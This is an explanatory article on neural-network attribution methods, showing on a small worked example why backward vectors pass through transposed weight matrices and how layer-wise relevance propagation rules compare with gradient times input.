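# Propagating attributions backward through the linear layers of neural networks

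## What is an attribution score, and what is sent backward to compute it?

An attribution method divides the credit for one output of a neural network among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, or among components inside the network. Each input or component receives a number, its attribution score, which is positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Developers use the scores to debug models. The scores could also show a doctor which part of an image led a network to predict a medical condition, an example given in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

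Most attribution methods start at the output and work back towards the input, one layer at a time. At each linear layer, where the network multiplies a vector by a matrix, the method converts the vector it is passing backward into one that fits the layer below. This conversion takes one line of algebra, but its guarantees are easy to overstate, partly because the literature uses the same few words for both the vector passed backward and the scores that come from multiplying that vector with the activations.

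### The forward pass

A network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. On a given input, every unit outputs one number, its activation, and a layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector. A linear layer multiplies its input vector, x, by a grid of numbers, the weight matrix W, whose values come from training. Each row of W holds one unit's weights for the incoming activations. The unit's activation is the inner product of its row with x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product of a and b is written a·b. In practice, a layer usually also adds a constant, the bias, to each result and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A layer with a bias is strictly affine, but nearly everyone calls it linear. Running all the layers in order, from input to output, is called the forward pass.

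A network small enough to follow by hand has two inputs, two hidden units between input and output, and one output unit, with no biases and no nonlinear functions. The input is x = (3, 1). The first weight matrix, W₁, has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), and the output unit has the weights (2, −1). The forward pass runs:

- h₁ = 1×3 + 2×1 = 5
- h₂ = 0×3 + 3×1 = 3
- y = 2×5 + (−1)×3 = 7

The attribution problem for this network is how to share out the 7.

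### One input, one chosen output

An attribution score is specific to one input and one chosen output. For a network with several output units, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define the problem as finding how much each input feature contributes to the value of a chosen target unit. In a classifier, the target is usually the unit for the correct class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the class's logit as the output, which is its raw score before the network turns scores into probabilities. The result is a vector with one attribution score per input feature.

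Sundararajan and colleagues include a second input, the baseline, in the definition because, they argue, blaming a cause means comparing with a case where the cause is absent. The all-zero input can serve as the baseline for the small network because it gives an output of zero.

Once a baseline is chosen, the obvious way to score a feature is to set it to zero, run the network again, and record how much the output changed. This needs a new forward pass for every feature, and Ancona and colleagues mention running times of up to hours for a single image. Methods that work backward need only one or a few forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of features, but Ancona and colleagues note that one can hardly relate the scores from these methods directly to a change in the output.

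### A single linear unit

For the output unit alone, the scores are easy to find because its activation is already a sum with one term per incoming activation. The natural scores are these terms, 2×5 = 10 for h₁ and −1×3 = −3 for h₂. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a paper that applies attribution to the way people walk, treats this as the reason linear models count as transparent, because feature i contributes its weight times its value and anyone can read off the products. If the unit has a bias, it is one more term in the sum and belongs to no feature.

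Removal gives the same numbers here. Setting h₂ to zero raises the output from 7 to 10, so h₂ contributed −3. Ancona and colleagues compared five attribution methods, including this one, and proved that all five give the same scores on a linear model. They also proved that the scores of any group of features add up to the change in output from removing the whole group when the model is linear, but that this fails for all five methods when the model is nonlinear.

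An earlier layer computed h₁ and h₂ from the inputs x₁ and x₂. Of the 5 in h₁, 3 came from x₁ and 2 from x₂, while all of h₂ came from x₂. So x₂ reaches the output by two routes, one that raises y and one that lowers it, and its score has to account for both. In a network with a thousand units per layer, each additional layer multiplies the number of routes by a thousand, so there are too many to follow one at a time. The problem is still tractable because a single vector per layer can hold the combined effect of all the routes from that layer to the output.

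### The backward vector and the scores

The backward vector at any layer is the vector whose inner product with the layer's activations gives the chosen output. At the output layer, it has a 1 in the position of the chosen output and zeros elsewhere. At the hidden layer of the example, it is (2, −1), because (2, −1)·(5, 3) = 7. Other vectors, such as (1.4, 0), also give 7 on this input, but only (2, −1) gives the correct output for every possible pair of hidden activations.

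Each attribution score is the product of one entry of the backward vector and the corresponding activation. These products are not summed.

| Hidden unit | Activation | Entry in the backward vector | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| h₂ | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Sum of scores | | | 7 |

If the input changes to x = (0, 1), the hidden activations are (2, 3) and the output is 1. The backward vector, which describes how the output depends on the hidden layer, is still (2, −1) because it depends only on the weights. The scores are now 4 and −3, which are the amounts the two activations contribute to the output for this input.

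The basic method passes the backward vector from layer to layer. Scores can be computed at any layer, but the method does not propagate them. To take the vector from h down to x, the method multiplies it by the transpose of W₁ (W₁ with its rows and columns exchanged), using the identity t·(Wx) = (Wᵀt)·x.

Names vary between papers. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, calls the entries multipliers and the scores contributions. A contribution is the multiplier times the activation's difference from a reference value. DeepLIFT sends the multipliers backward because computing the contributions directly becomes numerically unstable when that difference is small.

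*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) studies language models and calls the vector sent backward the effective target. A language model turns each input token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector called its embedding. It also has an unembedding vector for every token it might produce next, and the inner product of that vector with the network's final vector is the token's logit. The method starts from the unembedding vector of the token under study and sends it backward through the network to the input. An input token's score is the inner product of its embedding with the vector that arrives there. This is the same entry-by-entry product as before, summed over the embedding's entries to give one number per token.

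The most common name is simply the gradient. The partial derivative of the output with respect to one activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation alone changes slightly, and the gradient is the vector of these rates. For the output unit of the example the rates are the weights, 2 and −1, so gradient and backward vector coincide, as they do throughout a purely linear network. Backpropagation, the backward sweep that developers know from training, computes gradients efficiently. In training the sweep yields the derivative of an error measure with respect to the weights. For attribution the weights stay as they are, and the sweep yields the derivative of the chosen output S with respect to the activations. The scores are then

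score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ,

a formula that goes by the name "gradient times input". It remains in use. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a paper on language models that includes it among the methods under comparison, researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what networks compute) rediscovered it and gave it the new name attribution patching.

### Sensitivity and contribution

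Ancona and colleagues explain the reason for multiplying the gradient by the input with an example of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an investor should put the next dollar into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which the first supplied $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, evidently a slip, since the two must make up the total.) The first investment therefore contributed more, even though its gradient is smaller. The gradient's entries are rates of output per unit of input, and adding the rates for different features gives no meaningful total. Multiplying each rate by its input gives an amount of output, so one can sum these products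 and compare the sum with C.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. For a linear function the estimate is exact.

Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of answer local and the second global. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts their usage, in which a local attribution must be multiplied by the input before it estimates a change in the function's value. The labels are confusing, because elsewhere in the field "local" means that an explanation concerns a single prediction, and both kinds do. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues report in *Robust Explainability* (2021) that authors use attribution, relevance, importance, contribution and sensitivity as synonyms, and they themselves describe the parameters of a linear model as its attributions. Those parameters are the backward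 vector, and reading them as shares of the capital would rank the $10,000 investment above the $105,000 one.

Both quantities have legitimate uses. Someone who wants to change the output with the smallest possible change to the input needs the gradient. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved that one set of numbers cannot, in general, serve as both a pure sensitivity measure and a full account of the output. Their proof concerns piecewise-linear functions, which follow one linear formula in each region of the input space. A pure sensitivity measure should stay constant within a region, as the gradient does. A full account of the output should let one recover the output's value from the scores and the input. A map with one number per input feature cannot always satisfy both requirements, because a linear formula with D features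 has D weights and a bias, while the map has only D numbers.

### Conservation and completeness

Two properties make precise the idea that scores are shares of a total. Conservation requires the scores at each layer to add up to the same total, the chosen output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) made this the defining constraint of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the scores themselves, called relevance, backward through the layers. Completeness applies only to the input scores, which must add up to the output f(x), or to f(x) − f(x′) if the baseline x′ has a non-zero output.

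Conservation implies completeness. The only score at the top is that of the chosen output, and it equals f(x). Conservation keeps the sum of the scores the same from each layer to the one below, so the input scores also sum to f(x). The converse does not hold. In the example, a method that gave each input a score of 3.5 and each hidden unit a score of 0 would be complete, but it would not conserve the sum at the hidden layer.

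Scores that come from a backward vector conserve the total automatically when, at each layer, they are the terms of an inner product that equals the output. If the backward vector is the gradient, whether the inner product equals the output depends on the function. Sarpong and Commey write that gradient times input is complete only when f is linear, which is slightly too strict. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that it is also complete for networks without biases whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In such a network, multiplying the input by any positive k multiplies the output by k. Differentiating both sides of f(kx) = k f(x) with respect to k at k = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x), where ∇f is the gradient. This argument fails when the network has biases. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1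 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit.

Bach and colleagues warn that a decomposition satisfying conservation is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. As a bad example, they divide a linear classifier's output among its terms in proportion to their absolute values. In the small network, where the terms are 10 and −3, this rule would give h₁ 10/13 of the output of 7, about 5.4, and h₂ about 1.6. These scores add up to 7, but h₂ gets a positive score even though it lowered the output by 3.

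The absolute-size rule fails a further requirement, which Sundararajan and colleagues call linearity. If a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores should be the same weighted sum of theirs. Taken alone, the term 2h₁ gives h₁ a score of 10, and the term −h₂ gives h₂ a score of −3. Their sum must therefore give h₁ and h₂ those same scores, but the absolute-size rule gives different ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) states more generally that, on a linear function, completeness, linearity and a sensitivity condition together leave gradient times input as the only possible attribution.

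## Why must the vector sent backward change at every linear layer?

At the hidden layer of the small network, the backward vector is (2, −1), and its inner product with the activations h = (5, 3) is the output, 7. The input x = (3, 1) also needs a backward vector. We could reuse (2, −1), since x has two entries, as h does, but its inner product with x is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 rather than 7.

The vector (2, −1) can't be reused on x because its entries are amounts of output per unit of h₁ and h₂ respectively, not per unit of x₁ and x₂. The first hidden unit computes x₁ + 2x₂, so it doesn't correspond to x₁ just because both come first in their layers. Using (2, −1) on x is like multiplying a price per loaf by kilograms of flour. The mistake is obvious when the layers have different widths, because the vector has the wrong number of entries, but when the widths are equal the multiplication can still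 be done and gives a wrong answer.

### The transpose identity

Suppose W has m rows and n columns, so that it turns an input x with n entries into a vector Wx with m entries, and let t be a backward vector with m entries. Wᵢⱼ stands for the weight in row i and column j, with which input j enters unit i. Unit i outputs Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, so

t·(Wx) = Σᵢ tᵢ (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ) = Σⱼ (Σᵢ Wᵢⱼtᵢ) xⱼ = (Wᵀt)·x.

The middle step only changes the order of addition. The left side groups the terms by the unit they arrive at, and the right side groups them by the input they leave. The second bracket is the dot product of t with column j of W, which is row j of Wᵀ, so it equals entry j of Wᵀt. This holds for any W, including one that is rectangular or sends many different inputs to the same result.

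In the example, W₁ has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), so W₁ᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 3). Applied to (2, −1), it gives:

- first entry: 1×2 + 0×(−1) = 2
- second entry: 2×2 + 3×(−1) = 1

| Layer | Activations | Backward vector | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | (5, 3) | (2, −1) | 10, −3 | 7 |
| Input | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 6, 1 | 7 |

The second entry of (2, 1) combines the two routes from x₂ to the output. Each unit of x₂ adds 2×2 = 4 to the output through h₁ and subtracts 3 through h₂, for a net rate of 1. The forward pass copies x₂ to both hidden units, and the backward pass adds up what comes back from them. This pattern is general. *You Only Linearize Once* (Radul, Paszke and colleagues, 2022) points out that the transpose of a function that copies a number n times is a function that performs n summations. The addition also explains why no input has a negative score although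 h₂ does, since the score of x₂ includes both the −3 from h₂ and the larger 4 from h₁.

The transpose sign disappears when activations are written as rows, as they are in many papers on transformers, including that of Jantsch and colleagues. The forward step is then xW, the same reordering turns (xW)·t into x·(Wt), and the backward step multiplies t by W. The operation is the same, because a W written for row vectors is the transpose of a W written for column vectors.

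### Only one vector works for every input

As at the hidden layer, only one vector gives the right output on every input, though many do on a single input. To prove that this vector is Wᵀt, suppose v·x = t·(Wx) for all x, and let x have a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The left side is then the jth entry of v, and the right side is the jth entry of Wᵀt. This holds for every j, so v = Wᵀt.

The proof also shows that entry j is the output the linear network produces when input j is 1 and all the others are 0. In the example, the input (1, 0) gives h = (1, 0) and y = 2, and the input (0, 1) gives h = (2, 3) and y = 1.

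At a hidden layer, "every input" has to mean every conceivable vector of activations, including those that never occur. If two inputs feed a thousand hidden units through a linear layer, the activations that can occur fill only a plane in a thousand-dimensional space. Many different vectors sent backward would give the right output everywhere on that plane, but only one of them also gives the right output off it. This matters when someone sets a single hidden unit to zero, because doing so usually produces activations that no input could have produced.

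Besides leaving the vector unchanged, two plausible mistakes are multiplying it by W₁ itself and multiplying it by the inverse of W₁. The network's output is 2x₁ + x₂, so it is easy to work out for which inputs each mistake happens to give the right total.

| What happens to (2, −1) | Result | Inner product with (3, 1) | Right total when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by W₁ᵀ | (2, 1) | 7 | always |
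| Leave it unchanged | (2, −1) | 5 | x₂ = 0 |
| Multiply by W₁ | (0, −3) | −3 | x₁ = −2x₂ |
| Multiply by the inverse of W₁ | (8/3, −1/3) | 23/3 | x₁ = 2x₂ |

The last column shows that scores can have the correct total on one input and still be wrong. On x = (2, 1), the output is 5, and the scores given by the vector from the inverse also sum to 5. But those scores are 16/3 and −1/3, while the correct ones are 4 and 1.

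### Many layers

For a stack of linear layers, write a₀ for the input and aₗ = Wₗaₗ₋₁ for the activations of layer l. Start at the top layer, L, with the vector t_L that picks out the chosen output, and go down by the rule tₗ₋₁ = Wₗᵀtₗ. The identity gives

tₗ₋₁·aₗ₋₁ = (Wₗᵀtₗ)·aₗ₋₁ = tₗ·(Wₗaₗ₋₁) = tₗ·aₗ.

At the top, the inner product equals the chosen output by construction. This line shows that if the inner product equals the chosen output at layer l, it also does at layer l − 1. By induction, it equals the chosen output at every layer down to the input, so the scores satisfy conservation.

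The result is much older than neural networks. *An Introduction to Adjoint Problems* (Luchini and Bottaro, 2014) derives it for physical systems that evolve in steps, with each state equal to a matrix times the previous state, and traces the idea to a method for differential equations that Lagrange published in 1763. The transposed system is called the "adjoint", after his "équation adjointe". The derivation works by moving the brackets in a product. The output of three layers is t·(W₃(W₂(W₁x))). The forward pass evaluates this product from the right, and the backward pass evaluates it from the left. The backward pass therefore uses W₃ first, so the transposes are applied in reverse order, giving W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀ(W₃ᵀt)).

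Either way, every step multiplies one matrix by one vector. Luchini and Bottaro advise against multiplying the matrices together first and then applying the product to x, because that takes far more computation. With layers of 1,000 units, multiplying a matrix by a vector takes a million multiplications, whereas multiplying two matrices takes a billion by the ordinary method.

### What "preserving inner products" means

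The identity t·(Wx) = (Wᵀt)·x is a form of inner-product preservation, but in linear algebra the phrase more often means that (Wa)·(Wb) = a·b for any two vectors a and b. A matrix with this second property preserves all lengths and angles. A square matrix has it only if it is orthogonal, which means that WᵀW is the identity matrix. Trained weight matrices are generally not orthogonal, unlike rotations, reflections and reorderings of a vector's entries.

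W₁ does not preserve lengths or angles. It takes x = (3, 1), whose squared length is 10, to h = (5, 3), whose squared length is 34. The vector (1, −3) is at right angles to x, but W₁ sends it to (−5, −9), whose inner product with h is −52. Yet the inner product of the activation vector with the backward vector is still the same at each layer, 7 for x and −1 for (1, −3). This inner product is preserved for any matrix because the activation vector and the backward vector undergo different operations, whereas two activation vectors undergo the same one, so their inner product can change.

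The backward vector's length can also change from layer to layer. In the example, (2, −1) and (2, 1) happen to be equally long, but output weights of (1, 0) would have given (1, 0) at the hidden layer and (1, 2) at the input. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) bounds the length of a network's gradient by multiplying together the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, along with factors for the nonlinear functions. Over many layers, this product can become very large or very small. The individual scores can therefore grow large and cancel one another while still summing to the output.

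Orthogonal matrices are also exactly the ones whose transpose equals their inverse. The inverse recovers a layer's input from its output, as when the inverse of W₁ takes the activations (5, 3) back to the input (3, 1) that produced them. Many layers have no inverse because they discard information. Every matrix has a transpose, which takes a backward vector from a layer's output to its input.

Jantsch and colleagues call their backward step a "linearized inverse" of each block of the network, but their derivations take the gradient of a score with respect to the block's input, which gives transposes. Most of the matrices involved have no inverse. For example, the path through a single neuron reduces its whole input to one number, from which the input cannot be recovered. An exception is rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in certain vectors.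 There the backward step applies the inverse rotation, which is the same as the transpose.

Even an orthogonal layer changes the backward vector. If W₁ is instead a quarter-turn that sends x = (3, 1) to (−1, 3), the output is 2×(−1) − 1×3 = −5. The dot product of the unchanged vector (2, −1) with x is +5. Applying the transposed rotation to that vector gives (−1, −2), whose dot product with x is the correct −5.

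### Vectors and linear functionals

The transpose looks less like a trick once one sees the backward vector as shorthand for a function. A linear functional is a linear function that takes a vector and returns a single number. At the hidden layer of the example, the functional is "twice h₁ minus h₂". To get the functional that gives the same output from the input layer, substitute h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = 3x₂:

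2(x₁ + 2x₂) − 3x₂ = 2x₁ + x₂.

The coefficients are (2, 1), and we found them without using a transpose. The lower functional applies W₁ and then the upper functional. Multiplying the upper functional's coefficients by the transpose of W₁ gives the coefficients of this combined function. This composition also explains why we move backward through the network. We can always turn a functional on a layer's output into one on its input by running the layer first. Turning a functional on the input into one on the output requires undoing the layer, which may be impossible.

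The linear functionals on a vector space form another space, the dual space, whose members are called dual vectors. Luchini and Bottaro write that adjoint problems properly belong in the dual space. Activations and backward vectors belong to different spaces and go through a layer in opposite directions, but they are easy to confuse because both look like lists of numbers. Because they belong to different spaces, they also change differently when someone rewrites a layer in new coordinates.

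An inner product lets a vector stand for a functional. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, defines the adjoint of a linear map as the unique map that satisfies the identity for every pair of vectors, given an inner product on each of the two spaces. With the ordinary inner product, the adjoint is the transpose. If the inner product at the input layer counted first entries double, the vector standing for the same functional 2x₁ + x₂ would be (1, 1) instead of (2, 1). For the input (3, 1), it would still give 2×1×3 + 1×1 = 7. Luchini and Bottaro avoid choosing an inner product by defining everything through functionals.

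The attribution graphs in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) use both kinds of object. Each learned feature has a decoder vector, which it adds to the network's activations, and an encoder vector, whose inner product with the activations measures how strongly the feature is present. To score the connection between an earlier and a later feature, the paper pairs the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, after carrying one of them through the layers in between.

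### One backward pass for all the scores

Automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives of programs, uses the same identity. For a nonlinear layer, the Jacobian takes the place of W. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, and for a linear layer it is W itself. Radul and colleagues describe two ways to use it. The Jacobian-vector product converts a small change in the input into the resulting change in the output. The vector-Jacobian product converts a linear function of changes in the output into the corresponding linear function of changes in the input, which is the step that attribution needs. Chaining vector-Jacobian products from the output back to the input is called reverse-mode differentiation, and backpropagation is an instance of it.

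Radul and colleagues note that, for a network with n inputs and one chosen output, the forward method needs n evaluations to assemble the gradient, while the reverse method needs one. With two inputs, the forward method takes (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately, as in the proof of uniqueness. Radul and colleagues also prove that transposing a linear program never increases the computation it requires, apart from a small correction for the number of inputs and outputs. A backward pass through the linear layers therefore takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

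The saving depends on having few outputs and many things to score. Computing attributions for all 1,000 classes of an image classifier takes 1,000 backward vectors. Luchini and Bottaro give the general rule that working backward takes less computation when there are fewer outputs than inputs, and working forward takes less when there are more. In a purely linear network, one can also reuse each backward vector for any number of inputs. Nonlinear functions prevent this reuse because they make the Jacobian vary with the activations.

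Jantsch and colleagues measured how much time a single backward pass saves on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, their method took 129 seconds. Activation patching, which overwrites one component at a time and reruns the model, took 5,371 seconds. DePass, which splits the activations into one part per component and carries every part forward, took 5,452 seconds. On a set of short factual prompts, their method took 5 seconds and the other two took 15 seconds each. The three methods don't compute the same scores.

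Developers rarely have to write the transposition themselves. In *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, a linear layer that receives the vector u sends back Wᵀu for its input and the matrix uxᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢxⱼ, for its weights. Attribution uses only the result for the input. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, already multiplies by the transposed weights at every linear layer. LXT, software that computes LRP scores, relies on this, as described on its documentation page *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*. It changes the backward step only at activation functions, attention and normalization, then computes gradient times input in one ordinary backward pass.

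### Checking a backward pass with random vectors

Hand-written backward code is easy to get wrong, and the mistakes are hard to notice. Kia (2026) observes in *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* that an optimization algorithm with a faulty gradient usually doesn't crash. It keeps improving its objective, but more slowly, as it would on a hard problem. A faulty attribution is also easy to miss because it still looks like an ordinary list of scores.

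The dot-product test uses the transpose identity to check the code. It runs the forward code on a random x to get Wx and the backward code on a random t to get Wᵀt, then compares t·(Wx) with (Wᵀt)·x. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance or writing down the matrix, which is useful for operations such as convolutions, where the code never builds one. *PyLops* (2019) describes a Python library of linear operators, each with a forward and an adjoint routine, and its developers run the test on them as part of a suite of over 300 automated tests.

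According to Kia, the two inner products agree to a relative difference of about 10⁻¹⁴ or better when the code is correct and uses double precision, while a forgotten transpose on a non-symmetric matrix produces a discrepancy as large as the numbers themselves. In the small network, with t = (2, −1) and x = (3, 1), leaving out the transpose gives −3 on one side and 7 on the other. The vectors should be random because a hand-picked pair may be one of the coincidences in the table above. With (2, −1) and (2, 1), for example, the inverse of W₁ would pass the test. In a deep network, comparing the inner products layer by layer also quickly identifies the faulty step, as Luchini and Bottaro point out.

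The test checks only that the two routines are transposes of each other. Kia warns that a consistent pair of wrong routines passes it, so the two sides would still agree if both routines used the wrong weights. The test also misses a sign error in the vector that starts the backward pass. To catch such errors, Kia adds a finite-difference test. It moves the input a small distance forward and backward along a random direction, measures the change in the output per unit of distance, and compares this with the inner product of the gradient and the direction. If the sign is wrong, the relative error is about 2.

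Attribution methods that deliberately replace the derivative at nonlinear functions, such as LXT, fail this second test, but their linear layers should still pass the first.

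## How does passing scores backward compare with passing a vector backward?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends scores backward instead of a vector. It starts with the value of the chosen output, divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and so on down to the input layer. The total must stay the same from layer to layer, but many rules for dividing it meet this requirement. The simplest rule that Bach and colleagues propose gives the same scores as gradient times input in many networks. Several rules that people prefer in practice give different scores, and some of these produce nearly the same picture whichever output one chooses.

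### The basic rule

Write zᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼxⱼ for the contribution of input j to unit i, and zᵢ for the sum of the contributions to unit i. If unit i has relevance Rᵢ, input j gets the fraction zᵢⱼ/zᵢ of it. Most inputs feed many units, so the relevance of an input is the sum of what it gets from each:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ/zᵢ) Rᵢ.

To prove that this conserves the total, add up the relevances of all the inputs and change the order of addition:

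Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ (Σⱼ zᵢⱼ/zᵢ) Rᵢ = Σᵢ Rᵢ.

The bracket equals 1 because zᵢ is the sum of the zᵢⱼ. (A bias takes a fraction of its own, which complicates the total.)

In the small network, h₁ and h₂ get the fractions 10/7 and −3/7 of the output's relevance of 7, so their relevances are 10 and −3. The 10 is split 3 to 2 between x₁ and x₂, in proportion to their contributions to h₁, which gives 6 and 4. The whole −3 goes to x₂. The input scores are therefore 6 for x₁ and 4 − 3 = 1 for x₂, the same scores that the backward vector (2, 1) gave.

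The proof requires only that the fractions for each unit add up to 1, a condition that very different rules meet. In their 2025 paper on value bounds, Binder and colleagues arrange the fractions in a matrix with one column per unit and call a rule relevance conserving if every column sums to 1.

### Dividing each score by its activation

The agreement with the backward vector is no accident. Let tᵢ = Rᵢ/zᵢ, the relevance of unit i per unit of its activation. Putting zᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼxⱼ into the basic rule gives

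Rⱼ = xⱼ Σᵢ Wᵢⱼtᵢ,

and dividing both sides by xⱼ leaves tⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼtᵢ, which is entry j of Wᵀt. The scores follow a rule full of fractions, but their ratios to the activations simply go through the transpose. In the example, the ratio at the output is 7/7 = 1. At the hidden layer the ratios are 10/5 and −3/3, or (2, −1), and at the input they are 6/3 and 1/1, or (2, 1). These are the backward vectors.

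LRP passes relevance through a ReLU unchanged. If the unit is active, its activation equals its input sum z, so the ratio of relevance to value stays the same, as does the gradient. If the unit is inactive, it contributed nothing to the layer above, so its relevance is zero, and the gradient passed back through it is also zero. LRP's basic rule and gradient times input therefore agree on any network made of bias-free linear layers and ReLUs. With another nonlinear function f, the ratio is multiplied by the effective slope f(z)/z, whereas the gradient is multiplied by the derivative f′(z).

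Shrikumar and colleagues proved the equivalence by writing out two successive layers. The activation of each unit in between appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels and leaves a product of weights. The only remaining denominator is the activation at the top, which cancels if the output's relevance starts at the output's own value. The proof also allows max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several activations, and biases, provided that each denominator includes the bias. If the network ends in a sigmoid, the starting relevance no longer matches the last sum, because a sigmoid changes its input (it returns 0.5 for an input of 0, for example). Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by explaining the sum that enters the sigmoid.

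The two forms still differ as procedures. LRP has to recompute its fractions for every input, even in a purely linear network, where the backward vector can be reused. Bach and colleagues point out that the score form has the advantage of needing no derivatives, so it applies even where an activation function is discontinuous.

### Units whose contributions cancel

For the input x = (2, −1), the small network computes h₁ = 2 − 2 = 0, h₂ = −3 and y = 3. The backward vector (2, 1) gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −1. LRP gives h₁ a relevance of 0, which it must divide in the proportions 2/0 and −2/0. If the program skips the division and sends nothing back from h₁, x₁ gets 0 instead of 4 and x₂ gets 3 instead of −1, although the scores still add up to y.

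The correct attribution from h₁ is 4 to x₁ and −4 to x₂. These amounts sum to h₁'s relevance of 0, but we can't recover them from that sum. The backward vector's entry for h₁ is 2 regardless of the activation, and multiplying it by the contributions of 2 and −2 gives 4 and −4. Passing scores loses this rate at every unit whose activation is zero.

When a sum zᵢ is close to zero but not exactly zero, the basic rule divides one tiny number, Rᵢ, by another. This is harmless in exact arithmetic because Rᵢ contains the same small factor as zᵢ, but rounding errors can make the quotient inaccurate. The problem is worse if Rᵢ came from another rule and is not small. Bach and colleagues warn that the relevance passed down can then grow without bound. The ratio form never divides by zᵢ at a linear layer, so Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that gradient times input eliminates the numerical problem.

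### The ε rule

Bach and colleagues' first remedy, the ε rule, moves the denominator zᵢ away from zero. It replaces zᵢ with zᵢ + ε when zᵢ ≥ 0 and with zᵢ − ε when zᵢ < 0, where ε is a fixed positive number. Each unit then passes on only the fraction |zᵢ|/(|zᵢ| + ε) of its relevance, and the rest is lost.

With ε = 1, the small network loses relevance as follows:

- The output has z = 7 and passes on 7/8 of its relevance. The hidden units get 10×7/8 = 8.75 and −3×7/8 = −2.625, which sum to 6.125.
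- h₁ has z = 5 and passes on 5/6 of its 8.75, giving 4.375 to x₁ and 2.917 to x₂.
- h₂ has z = 3 and passes on 3/4 of its −2.625, giving −1.969 to x₂.
- The input scores are 4.375 and 0.948, which sum to 5.323.

About 24% of the output is lost after two layers. With ε = 0.01, the scores would sum to 6.98. In the ratio form, the rule multiplies each entry of the backward vector by |zᵢ|/(|zᵢ| + ε) before applying Wᵀ, so the scores approach gradient times input as ε shrinks.

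Because units with small sums lose the largest share of their relevance, the rule can raise the total. Suppose two units have relevances of 10 and −3 and sums of 100 and 1. With ε = 1 they pass on 9.9 and −1.5, so the total rises from 7 to 8.4. People also use values of ε larger than they need to prevent division by zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, sets ε to 1 in the network's final classification layer. There, a unit whose sum is 0.1 passes on only an eleventh of its relevance.

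### Treating positive and negative contributions separately

The αβ rule, also from the original LRP paper, avoids cancellation without losing relevance. It divides the positive contributions to a unit by their own sum, zᵢ⁺, and the negative ones by theirs, zᵢ⁻. Numbers of the same sign cannot cancel, so neither sum comes near zero unless all its terms do. The rule is

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (α zᵢⱼ⁺/zᵢ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻/zᵢ⁻) Rᵢ, with α − β = 1,

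where zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zᵢⱼ⁻ is the same for negative ones. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of the one in later papers.) The fractions add up to α − β = 1, so the rule conserves the total as long as the unit has contributions of both signs. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output of the small network sends 14 to h₁ and −7 to h₂. Below h₁ the rule breaks down, because h₁ has no negative contributions to take the β part, and a program must treat such units as a special case.

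Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions. In the small network, h₁ then gets the whole 7 and h₂ gets nothing, and the 7 splits 3 to 2 between x₁ and x₂. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, but the z⁺ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The z⁺ rule also arises from deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates relevance one layer at a time by first-order expansions. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that the two give identical results on ReLU networks.

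A more recent variant, the γ rule, multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before computing the fractions. It equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and, according to Binder and colleagues, approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows.

| Rule | Hidden scores | Input scores | Sum at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10, −3 | 6, 1 | 7 |
| ε = 1 | 8.75, −2.625 | 4.375, 0.948 | 5.323 |
| γ = 1 | 8.24, −1.24 | 4.94, 2.06 | 7 |
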